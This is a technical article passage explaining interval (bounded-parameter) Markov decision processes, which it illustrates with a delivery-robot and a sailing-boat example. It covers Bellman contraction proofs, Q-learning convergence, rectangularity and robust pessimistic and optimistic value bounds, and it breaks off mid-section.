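# Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes and robust reinforcement learning with interval transition probabilities

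## Markov decision processes and the problem of unknown probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. Solving an MDP requires the probability of every possible step, but in practice these probabilities come from limited data or guesswork. A bounded-parameter MDP, or interval MDP, replaces each probability with a lower and an upper bound. Many ordinary MDPs fit within the bounds, and any of them may be the true one. Interval methods are used to find results that hold for all of them, such as the minimum reward from following a plan. These methods adapt the theory of ordinary MDPs, in which every probability has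 a single known value.

### States, actions and values

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that this action leads to state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

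A delivery robot at a dock, for example, has a parcel to take to a customer. A short corridor leads to the customer, but its floor may be slippery. If the robot takes the corridor, it may reach the customer, spin its wheels and stay at the dock, or slide into a stairwell and remain there. A carpeted detour avoids this risk but takes one more step. The robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9.

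| State | Action | Next state and probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Short route | Customer 0.85, dock 0.10, stairwell 0.05 | 0 |
| Dock | Long route | Carpet 1 | 0 |
| Carpet | Drive on | Customer 1 | 0 |
| Customer | Hand over | Finished 1 | 10 |
| Stairwell | Wait | Stairwell 1 | 0 |
| Finished | Wait | Finished 1 | 0 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of models with uncertain probabilities, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) allow a policy to depend on the whole history and to choose actions at random. For discounted rewards in a finite MDP with known probabilities, some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state does at least as well as any other.

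The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ assumes the best policy is followed after action $a$. Given $Q^*$, an agent can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state $s$.

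### The Bellman equation and its single solution

The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best value available in the next state. For the robot, handing over the parcel is worth 10, driving on from the carpet is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the long route is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The robot may end up back at the dock if it takes the short route, so if that route is the better one, its value $x$ appears on both sides of the equation $x = 0.9\,(0.85 \times 10 + 0.10\,x + 0.05 \times 0)$, which gives $x = 7.65/0.91 \approx 8.41$. This exceeds 8.1, so the short route is optimal.

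$Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, which raises the question whether a solution exists and whether there is only one. Write $T$ for the operation that takes any table of Q-values and returns the right-hand side of the equation computed from it. A solution is then a fixed point of $T$, a table that $T$ leaves unchanged. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give a short proof that $T$ has exactly one. Take two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $\|Q_1-Q_2\|$ stand for the largest gap between them at any state and action. The rewards cancel when one subtracts, so

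$$|TQ_1(s,a)-TQ_2(s,a)| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Big|\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')-\max_{a'}Q_2(s',a')\Big| \le \gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|.$$

The second inequality holds because the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries, and because an average of gaps, weighted by probabilities that sum to 1, cannot exceed the largest gap. Each application of $T$ therefore multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most $\gamma$, which makes $T$ a contraction.

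$T$ has at most one fixed point. If two tables were both fixed points, applying $T$ would leave the distance between them unchanged, but it would also multiply that distance by at most $\gamma < 1$, so the distance must be zero. Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that a fixed point exists. Applying $T$ repeatedly produces changes that shrink geometrically, so the tables converge to a limit.

The same argument gives an algorithm, value iteration, which starts from any table and applies $T$ repeatedly. After $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error, a bound that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states for the Q-function. Starting from zeros in the robot's case, the estimate for the short route runs 0, 7.65, 8.34, 8.40 and then stays within 0.01 of its limit. The general bound is looser. With an initial error of 10 and $\gamma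 = 0.9$, it guarantees an error below 0.1 only after 44 rounds. The guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and at $\gamma = 1$ the inequality shows only that distances do not grow. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats contraction as fundamental because it gives both a unique solution and fast convergence to it. The interval versions of the update are also contractions when there is a discount factor.

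### Chance inside the model and ignorance of the model

The robot's MDP already includes the uncertainty of individual outcomes. A robot that takes the short route slides into the stairwell on 5% of its attempts, and no amount of study can predict which ones. The Bellman equation handles this uncertainty completely by averaging over the outcomes. Not knowing whether the probability is 5% or 15% is a different kind of uncertainty, because the probability has a definite value that more measurements would reveal.

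Averaging the possible values of an unknown probability works for a single attempt but can give wrong answers over many. If the robot's chance of falling is either 0.05 or 0.15, depending on the floor, and the two seem equally likely, then the designer's probability of a fall on one attempt is 0.10. But the robot meets the same floor on every attempt. An MDP with a fall probability of 0.10 gives a 35% chance of ten attempts without a fall, while an even mixture of the two floors gives 40% (counting only falls, and putting a fresh robot at the dock whenever needed). The averaged model also doesn't change with evidence. After five falls in a row its fall probability is still 0.10, while a designer who kept the two possibilities separate would be nearly sure of the worse floor.

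The Bayesian approach to unknown transition probabilities places a probability distribution on the possible models and updates it with data. This requires a prior distribution, and sometimes nobody has a defensible one. With bounds, the designer specifies a range for each probability without saying which values in it are more likely. As a result, bounds cannot support statements about average performance across the possible models.

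### How one wrong probability changes the best action

Suppose now that the corridor's true fall probability is 0.10 and that the chance of reaching the customer is correspondingly 0.80, with everything else as before. Always taking the short route is then worth $7.2/0.91 \approx 7.91$. The long route is still worth 8.1, so it has become the better choice. The switch happens at a fall probability of 0.081:

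| True fall probability | Value of always taking the short route | Value of the long route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.41 | 8.10 | Short |
| 0.081 | 8.10 | 8.10 | Either |
| 0.10 | 7.91 | 8.10 | Long |
| 0.30 | 5.93 | 8.10 | Long |

A designer who plans with a probability of 0.05 when the true value is 0.10 expects 8.41 and gets 7.91. The best policy would have achieved only 0.19 more. The other 0.31 of the shortfall comes from the overoptimistic estimate, since no policy could have achieved it. If the true probability is 0.30, the same plan falls more than 2 short of the best possible 8.1.

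Errors of this size are common. Suppose the designer sends the robot down the corridor twenty times and estimates the probability of a fall as the share of runs that end in one. One fall gives 0.05 and two give 0.10, so one more fall changes the choice of route. If the true probability is 0.10, twenty runs produce at most one fall about 39% of the time, and the designer then picks the wrong route.

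In larger problems the errors can also build up. An error that changes values by up to $\delta$ in one Bellman update can shift the final values by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, if it keeps recurring. The robot's one-step error of 0.45 grows only to 0.49, because a run down the corridor usually ends the task. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, study the growth of such errors in general. They use a limit on the estimation error to bound the reward lost when a planner computes a policy from estimated probabilities but the system follows the true ones.

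El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warn that optimal solutions "may be very sensitive" to the transition probabilities, and they list estimation error as an obstacle to using MDPs on real problems. Not every solution is this sensitive. If the detour had been much shorter or much longer, no plausible error about the floor would have changed the robot's route. Disappointing performance is harder to avoid, and *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) notes that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected.

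### Learning without the probabilities

Reinforcement learning starts from the position that nobody supplies the probabilities. The agent acts, observes the next state and the reward, and improves its behaviour from that experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, does this without building an explicit model. The agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it changes one entry:

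$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the value of the latest outcome. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a current value of 8.41 for the short route, a fall into the stairwell lowers the entry to 7.57, while a successful crossing raises it to 8.47. The entry is a running average of single outcomes, which replaces the sum over probabilities in the Bellman equation.

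Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries of a finite table converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the estimate move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise from single outcomes die away. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update of a pair meets both step-size requirements. A constant step size has an infinite sum of squares, so the entry for the short route would keep jumping with every fall. Steps of $1/n^2$ have a finite sum, so the estimate may stop short of the correct value.

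Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that visiting every state-action pair infinitely often is a strong requirement, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. For the robot, this means trying the slippery corridor again and again, with a replacement robot after every fall. The theorem also assumes that the agent stores its values in a table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations.

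Q-learning still faces the problem of unknown probabilities because it implicitly acts on an estimated model. In their proof, Watkins and Dayan represent the agent's past as a deck of cards, one for each experience, and construct an artificial MDP that replays transitions drawn from the deck. At every moment, the agent's table is exactly the optimal Q-function of this artificial MDP. Regehr and Ayoub's version of the argument shows that the artificial MDP's transition probabilities are weighted frequencies of what the agent has seen, and that they converge to the true probabilities under the two conditions. After twenty trips down the corridor, this estimate can be as wrong as the designer's, and the table holds one number per action with no indication of how far off it might be.

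### How interval models arose

Work on MDPs with uncertain probabilities is nearly as old as the subject. Silver (1963) studied the problem in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Ten years later, Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated it both as a Bayesian problem and as a game in which the decision maker picks the policy and an imagined opponent, whom later authors call nature, picks the probabilities. They gave algorithms for the case in which nature works against the decision maker (max-min) and the case in which it helps (max-max). They also used these pessimistic and optimistic solutions as lower and upper bounds on the return in the Bayesian problem.

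Chelsea White and Hany Eldeib first studied imprecision in a parameter of the rewards or preferences, in *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs* (White and El-Deib, 1986). Their later paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), moved the imprecision to the transitions. For each state and action, a finite list of linear inequalities limits the transition probabilities, and they compute max-min policies under these limits. They thought such inequalities were well suited to expressing statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. An inequality can relate several probabilities, for instance "a fall is at most half as likely as a wheel spin". Intervals are the simpler case in which each inequality limits only one probability.

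Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) singled out and named that case in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. They were motivated partly by the size of planning problems. In a companion paper, Dean, Givan and Leach (1997, online copy 2013) merge states that behave almost alike to give the planner a smaller model. Suppose a hundred floor tiles become one state called "corridor", and the chance of a fall ranges from 0.03 on the driest tile to 0.08 on the wettest. The merged state has no single fall probability, so the model gives it the interval from 0.03 to 0.08. Merging creates this interval even when the planner knows the exact probability for every tile. Their prototype made models substantially smaller, though they called the test problems "toy" ones and the evidence of questionable value.

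The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents the model as an efficiently solvable special case of the older imprecise-parameter models and recommends it when no prior probabilities are available. Its algorithms converge in a polynomial number of iterations for a fixed discount factor. Suilen and colleagues trace today's robust MDPs, which allow sets of probabilities of almost any shape, to this model and to interval Markov chains. Interval Markov chains have no actions, and researchers in formal verification had developed them separately.

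## What a set of intervals represents

An interval MDP has the same states, actions and discount factor as an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower bound $\ell(s,a,s')$ and an upper bound $u(s,a,s')$ in place of a single probability. It stands for the set of all MDPs whose transition probabilities satisfy

$$\ell(s,a,s') \le P(s'\mid s,a) \le u(s,a,s') \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a) = 1$$

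for every state and action. Dean and colleagues add a condition on the bounds themselves:

$$\sum_{s'} \ell(s,a,s') \;\le\; 1 \;\le\; \sum_{s'} u(s,a,s').$$

At least one distribution fits the intervals for an action if the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds sum to at least 1. If the lower bounds summed to 1.1, any distribution would have to fall below one of them, and if the upper bounds summed to 0.9, any distribution would have to exceed one of them. When both conditions hold, we can construct a distribution by giving each next state its lower bound, then raising the probabilities one at a time, without exceeding any upper bound, until they sum to 1.

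Rewards can have intervals too. Dean and colleagues assume exact rewards to keep the presentation simple and describe the extension as straightforward.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot gives these bounds for the short route from the dock:

| Next state | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Dock | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Stairwell | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The lower bounds sum to 0.83 and the upper bounds to 1.25, so the definition accepts them.

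### Unreachable bounds and the shape of the set

No MDP in this set gives the robot a 0.95 chance of reaching the customer. The dock and the stairwell take at least 0.05 and 0.03, which leaves at most 0.92. The same reasoning tightens any bound. Leaving out $s$ and $a$, the reachable limits for a next state $s'$ are

$$\ell'(s') = \max\Big\{\ell(s'),\; 1-\sum_{t\neq s'} u(t)\Big\}, \qquad u'(s') = \min\Big\{u(s'),\; 1-\sum_{t\neq s'} \ell(t)\Big\}.$$

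For the robot, tightening changes only the customer's upper bound. One pass over the original bounds is enough, because some distribution within those bounds attains each new limit. If the limit for $s'$ is one minus the sum of the other states' lower bounds, setting those states to their lower bounds attains it. If the limit is the original $u(s')$, the other states can take the remaining probability within their own bounds. Tightening removes no MDP from the set, because it excludes only probabilities that no MDP in the set has.

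With three next states, the probabilities of returning to the dock and of falling determine the probability of reaching the customer. The allowed distributions therefore form a flat region. The bounds on the dock and the stairwell make it a rectangle, and the customer's lower bound of 0.75 cuts off the corner where the other two sum to more than 0.25. Five corners remain:

| Customer | Dock | Stairwell |
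|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

This region is a polytope, meaning it has flat sides and finitely many corners. Every allowed distribution is a weighted average of the corners. When the value of each next state is fixed, the expected value is linear in the probabilities, so at least one corner is always a worst case. The corners also show that nature can't choose the three probabilities independently. For example, if it sets the probability of a fall to 0.15, it can't set the probability of a wheel spin above 0.10.

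If an interval has a lower bound of 0 and a positive upper bound, the MDPs in the set can have different supports. For example, an interval from 0 to 0.15 for the stairwell would cover both corridors where a fall is unlikely and corridors where it is impossible. This is not a problem for discounted values. Suilen and colleagues, who also consider rewards without a discount factor, define intervals so that a lower bound of 0 is allowed only if the upper bound is also 0.

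### Where the intervals come from

Most intervals are estimated from counts of observed transitions. A designer who has watched the robot take the corridor many times can form a confidence interval for each outcome, and the interval MDP then contains the true MDP with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For an action that nobody has tried, every interval runs from 0 to 1. Knowledge of the building or the machinery can narrow these intervals without any data. For example, no door leads from the dock to the upper floor, so that transition has an upper bound of 0.

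In *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, Delgado, Sanner and colleagues give three reasons why exact probabilities may be unavailable: experts are imprecise or contradict each other, there is too little data, or the probabilities change over time because the state omits relevant information. In their traffic light example, the share of cars turning left changes with the hour, the season, holidays and the traffic at other junctions. Few controllers track all these factors, but a range of turning probabilities can cover the resulting variation.

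The third source is the merging of similar states, as with the hundred floor tiles. Dean and colleagues need it because they describe a state by a list of variables, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Consider two corridor tiles, with "drive on" as the action:

| From | To customer | To stairwell | To either tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Tile 2 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
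| Merged corridor | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The merged model no longer distinguishes the tiles, so only the total probability of staying on them matters. The intervals also allow distributions that neither tile has, such as 0.87, 0.07 and 0.06.

Dean and colleagues control the loss of detail with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They call a grouping of states $\varepsilon$-homogeneous if, for any two states in the same block, the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and, under every action, so do the probabilities of moving into each block. The largest difference between the tiles is 0.04, so they can be merged at a tolerance of 0.04 but not at 0.03. The algorithm starts by grouping states with nearly equal rewards into blocks, then splits any block whose states differ too much until no such block is left.

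With $\varepsilon = 0$ this yields the smallest exact grouping. With a positive tolerance, more than one grouping may be possible. If three tiles have fall probabilities of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 and the tolerance is 0.01, the middle tile can join either of the other two. The algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily, so it may miss the smallest grouping.

More data can't narrow an interval that comes from merging states into a block. Only splitting the block again can narrow it, and that makes the model larger.

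### Distance bounds and general polytopes

Intervals limit each probability separately. A common alternative limits the total distance from an estimated distribution $\tilde P$:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\big| \le d(s,a).$$

Suilen and colleagues call the resulting model an $L_1$-MDP, after the name for this distance. With $d = 0.10$, nature can move a total probability of at most 0.05 from some next states to others, because the distance counts any moved probability twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added.

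For three next states, intervals of plus or minus 0.05 around the same estimate give the same set as the distance bound, because the three changes sum to zero and their total size is therefore always twice the largest one. With more next states, the two sets differ. If ten next states each have an estimate of 0.10, intervals of plus or minus 0.05 let nature raise five probabilities by 0.05 and lower the other five by 0.05, which moves 0.25 of the probability. The distance bound still allows only 0.05 to move. This comparison makes the distance bound look somewhat tighter than it would be in practice, since a bound estimated from data has to widen as the number of next states grows.

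Intervals are better than a distance bound when some transition probabilities are known more precisely than others, because a distance bound has a single number for the whole distribution. An engineer may know the chance of a wheel spin to within 0.01 but the chance of a fall only to within 0.10. For both kinds of set, a planner can find the worst-case distribution by sorting the next states by value.

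The general polytopes that White and Eldeib used can also limit the ratio of two probabilities, which neither intervals nor a distance bound can do exactly. Value iteration must then solve a linear program for each state and action in every round, which is slower than sorting.

In the models of Delgado and colleagues, a state consists of several variables, and the probability of a next state is a product of uncertain probabilities, one for each variable. This makes the optimisation problem nonlinear, and they identify solving it repeatedly as the main bottleneck. By grouping states that share the same problem and approximating the solutions, they solved their models up to two orders of magnitude faster than with ordinary dynamic programming.

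### Rectangularity

An interval MDP constrains the transition distribution for each state-action pair separately. Nature can therefore combine any allowed distribution at the dock with any allowed distribution on the carpet, a property called rectangularity. Iyengar (2005) made it the central condition of his robust dynamic programming.

The assumption is often false. Suppose a small boat sails to an island on Monday and returns on Tuesday. It needs a west wind on the way out and any other wind on the way back. The wind is westerly with the same probability $p$ each day, independently, and all anyone knows is that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The trip succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.24 at either end. An interval MDP has one interval for Monday and another for Tuesday, and nature can fill them in separately:

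| Model | Lowest chance of success | Highest chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One $p$ for both days | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Separate intervals | $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ | $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ |

A probability of 0.16 requires the west wind to be unlikely on Monday and likely on Tuesday, which no single value of $p$ permits. The interval bounds are still correct because the larger set contains every case that can occur, but the range is twenty times as wide. The wider range can also change the decision. If a motorboat has a 20% chance of completing the trip, the robust policy for the interval model selects it, although the sailing boat would do better for every possible $p$.

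Ignoring a link does not change the worst case when the same value is worst in both places. If both legs had needed a west wind, the probability of success would be $p^2$, which ranges from 0.16 to 0.36 with or without the link.

Planners accept rectangularity because it allows them to work on one state at a time. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* explains that the Bellman operator extends to the worst case under this kind of independence. In the boat's model, a planner working backward picks the worst value for Tuesday, $p = 0.6$, and then the worst value for Monday, $p = 0.4$. If the two values must be equal, the planner has to choose them together, and in a large model one shared value may affect thousands of states.

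Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in an article also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal robust policy over a general set is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Suilen and colleagues summarise the article's results for discounted rewards. For convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members, as interval sets do, they are:

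| Links that nature must respect | Policies among which an optimal one exists | Computing the worst case of a given policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | One fixed action in each state | Polynomial time |
| Between actions in the same state | Fixed odds for the actions in each state | Polynomial time |
| Between different states | Random choice that may depend on the whole history | NP-hard |

Without convexity, the computation is NP-hard even when there are no links.

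Suilen and colleagues give an example in which a single number between 0.1 and 0.9 governs two actions in one state. A high number is bad for one action and good for the other. If nature sees the agent's action before picking the number, it can limit the expected reward to 55. If nature must pick first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent gets 75 whichever action it takes. An agent that always took the same action would still get only 55, because nature would adapt the number to it. Tossing a fair coin between the actions guarantees 75, which is why policies in the middle row of the table may need to randomise.

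Memory can be useful when the transition probabilities of different states are linked. If the floors in the robot's building are either all dry or all wet, a slide in the first corridor is evidence that the second is wet too. Suilen and colleagues call a finite list of complete MDPs, here one for dry floors and one for wet, a multi-environment MDP. Separate intervals for each corridor would lose the link between them, because they allow one corridor to be wet and the other dry.

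### Keeping the links with shared parameters

A parametric MDP writes its transition probabilities as formulas in a few unknown numbers, such as $p$ and $1-p$ for the boat. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses these formulas to get narrower intervals from the same data. In its running example, a controller sends messages to a Mars rover over two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The chance that a message gets through is a weighted sum of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with known weights that depend on the rover's position.

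Suppose the data put $\theta_1$ between 0.6 and 0.8 and $\theta_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. At a third position, the chance is the average of the two reliabilities. The rover has hardly visited this position, so the data from there only narrow the chance to between 0.2 and 0.9, but the first two intervals imply that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues combines all such constraints into one region of possible parameter values and computes the smallest and largest value of every formula over that region. The result is again an interval MDP, which any interval MDP solver can handle.

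The constraints may also contradict each other. If the data had shown the average to be between 0.75 and 0.9, no pair of reliabilities would fit. When the formulas are correct, the probability of this is at most the error rate the designer chose for the intervals, so an empty region is evidence that the formulas are wrong. Plain intervals would hide the conflict. Schnitzer and colleagues fall back on plain intervals when the region is empty.

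They tested the method on six benchmark problems with two to six parameters each, in three sizes per problem. From 100,000 simulated runs they computed, at 99.9% confidence, a lower and an upper bound on the value of the policy that is optimal in the true MDP. These are results for the smallest version of four of the problems:

| Problem | Plain intervals | Refined intervals | Reduction in width |
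|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (probability) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | 30-fold |
| Betting game (expected reward) | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 | 18-fold |
| Aircraft (probability) | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 3-fold |
| Engagement (expected reward) | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45 | 2-fold |

For the rover, plain intervals give no guarantee on the success probability, while the refined ones guarantee almost one half. Refining the intervals raised the running time from 92 to 115 seconds. The baseline was also stronger than ordinary interval learning, because it already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. The gains depend on having the right formulas, and the test problems suit the method well. In the rover problem, six parameters govern about a million transitions.

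Bounding each parameter separately and ignoring how the parameters constrain one another takes less computation, but in the engagement problem it gave a range of 16.6 to 5422, far worse than plain intervals. A tighter version of the method lets nature choose a complete set of parameter values from the region separately for each state and action. It produced the narrowest bounds but did not finish the rover problem within two hours. The refined intervals take more computation as the number of distinct formulas grows, and the largest version of one problem, with 185,209 formulas, also exceeded the time limit.

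All of these versions restore rectangularity before solving the model. Nature can still use different parameter values in different states, so the method would not tighten the bounds on the boat's trip. Both of the boat's intervals already give $p$ a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the bounds would remain 0.16 and 0.36.

### Nature choosing once or at every visit

A robot whose wheels spin on the short route returns to the dock and may try again. The intervals don't specify whether nature must use the same distribution on each attempt. A fixed distribution suits a floor that never changes, while one that can vary suits the traffic light. Delgado and colleagues let nature pick a new distribution for every state, action and time step. Iyengar and, independently, El Ghaoui and Nilim introduced the distinction between fixed and varying distributions in 2005.

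If nature may change the transition distribution between visits to a state, it may also keep it the same, so the worst case is at least as bad for the agent as when the distribution is fixed. Iyengar showed that for reward maximisation under rectangularity the two worst cases are equal, provided the agent's policy depends only on the current state. Each time the robot returns to the dock, the same policy and intervals apply from then on. The distribution that was worst for the robot on the last visit is therefore still the worst, and switching to another can't reduce its expected reward further.

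Memory doesn't improve an agent's worst-case value against a fixed nature, even though it could help the agent learn which distribution it faces. According to Dean and colleagues, the set contains one pessimistic MDP whose optimal value is the lowest at every state. No policy, with or without memory, can beat that value in that MDP, and the robust policy guarantees at least that value in every MDP in the set.

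The equality can fail when success depends on the past. Suppose a model of the boat trip has a single state, "waiting for today's wind", which the boat visits on both days. Success requires a west wind on the first day and a different wind on the second, but the state does not record the day. A fixed nature keeps the chance of success between 0.24 and 0.25, while a varying one can make it anything from 0.16 to 0.36. Adding the day to the state makes success depend on the current state alone, but this creates two states with separate intervals, so even a fixed nature can lower the chance to 0.16. Suilen and colleagues also report cases where fixed and varying natures give different values because the agent can't observe its state, even though the intervals are rectangular.

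For merged states, the intervals must allow transition probabilities to vary from step to step. A robot in the merged corridor follows tile 1's probabilities on one step and tile 2's on the next, so no single MDP in the set describes its movement. Dean and colleagues note that the original MDP generally lies outside the set that the merge produces. The bounds still apply to the original MDP because they hold even if the distribution changes at every step.

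## Computing lower and upper bounds on values and Q-functions

Each MDP in an interval MDP has its own optimal Q-function. Because there are usually infinitely many of these functions, a planner computes only the lowest and highest values that they assign to each state-action pair. It does this with two versions of the Bellman update, one using the transition probabilities within the intervals that minimize the agent's expected value and the other using those that maximize it.

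### The two Bellman updates

Write $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for the set of distributions that fit the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. The pessimistic and optimistic updates of a table $Q$ are

$$(\underline{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

$$(\overline{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

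The agent takes the best next action in both updates, while nature chooses the transition probabilities that minimize the value in the pessimistic update $\underline{T}$ and maximize it in the optimistic update $\overline{T}$. The pessimistic update is the robust Bellman operator. If the rewards also have intervals, $\underline{T}$ uses the lowest reward and $\overline{T}$ the highest. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*, Van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes (2025) state both updates for general sets of models, including models with infinitely many states, and prove that they lead to bounds on the optimal Q-function. The proof for a finite interval MDP takes only a few lines.

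### Why the updates converge

Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be two tables, and let $d$ be the largest absolute difference between their corresponding entries. Let $V_1(s')$ and $V_2(s')$ be the largest entries of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ in state $s'$. As in an ordinary MDP, $V_1$ and $V_2$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. We write $p\cdot V$ for the average of $V$ under the distribution $p$.

Let $p_2$ be nature's worst distribution for $V_2$. Nature could also use $p_2$ against $V_1$, so

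$$\min_p\, p\cdot V_1 \;\le\; p_2\cdot V_1 \;\le\; p_2\cdot V_2 + d \;=\; \min_p\, p\cdot V_2 + d.$$

Swapping $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most $d$. The rewards cancel and the discount factor multiplies the difference between the minima, so $\|\underline{T}Q_1-\underline{T}Q_2\| \le \gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|$.

For the optimistic update, let $p_1$ be nature's best distribution for $V_1$. Then

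$$\max_p\, p\cdot V_1 \;=\; p_1\cdot V_1 \;\le\; p_1\cdot V_2 + d \;\le\; \max_p\, p\cdot V_2 + d,$$

and the same exchange completes the argument. Both updates are contractions, so each has exactly one fixed point, which repeated updating approaches from any starting table. Call the fixed points $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$, and their largest entries in each state $\underline{V}(s)$ and $\overline{V}(s)$. Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*, prove the contraction for models with a continuous range of actions. Without a discount factor, the inequality no longer shows that distances shrink.

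### Why the fixed points enclose every optimal Q-function

Both updates are monotone. If $Q_1 \le Q_2$ in every entry, the same inequality holds after either update is applied to both, because raising the value of a next state can't lower an average, a minimum or a maximum.

Now take any MDP $M$ in the set, with ordinary Bellman update $T_M$ and optimal Q-function $Q^*_M$. Nature may choose $M$'s own probabilities, so for every table $Q$

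$$\underline{T}Q \;\le\; T_M Q \;\le\; \overline{T}Q.$$

Substituting $Q^*_M$ for $Q$ gives $\underline{T}Q^*_M \le Q^*_M$, since $T_M$ leaves $Q^*_M$ unchanged. Applying $\underline{T}$ to both sides gives $\underline{T}^2Q^*_M \le \underline{T}Q^*_M \le Q^*_M$, and repeating this step produces tables that never exceed $Q^*_M$. These tables converge to $\underline{Q}$, so $\underline{Q} \le Q^*_M$. The same steps with $\overline{T}$ and the inequalities reversed give $Q^*_M \le \overline{Q}$.

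The proof uses only the fact that $M$ belongs to the set, so if the estimated intervals contain the true MDP with probability 95%, the bounds on the Q-function hold for all states and actions simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

### When the bounds are the tightest possible

Under rectangularity, these bounds are the tightest possible. For each state and action, some allowed distribution over next states minimizes the expected value of $\underline{V}$. Rectangularity allows these distributions to be chosen independently, so together they form a single MDP $\underline{M}$ in the set. $\underline{Q}$ is a fixed point of the ordinary Bellman update for $\underline{M}$, and that update has only one fixed point, so $\underline{Q}$ is the optimal Q-function of $\underline{M}$. Similarly, $\overline{Q}$ is the optimal Q-function of some MDP $\overline{M}$ in the set. Raising any entry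 of $\underline{Q}$ or lowering any entry of $\overline{Q}$ would therefore exclude the optimal Q-function of one of these MDPs.

This also settles whether it matters who moves first. In general,

$$\max_\pi \min_M V^\pi_M(s) \;\le\; \min_M \max_\pi V^\pi_M(s).$$

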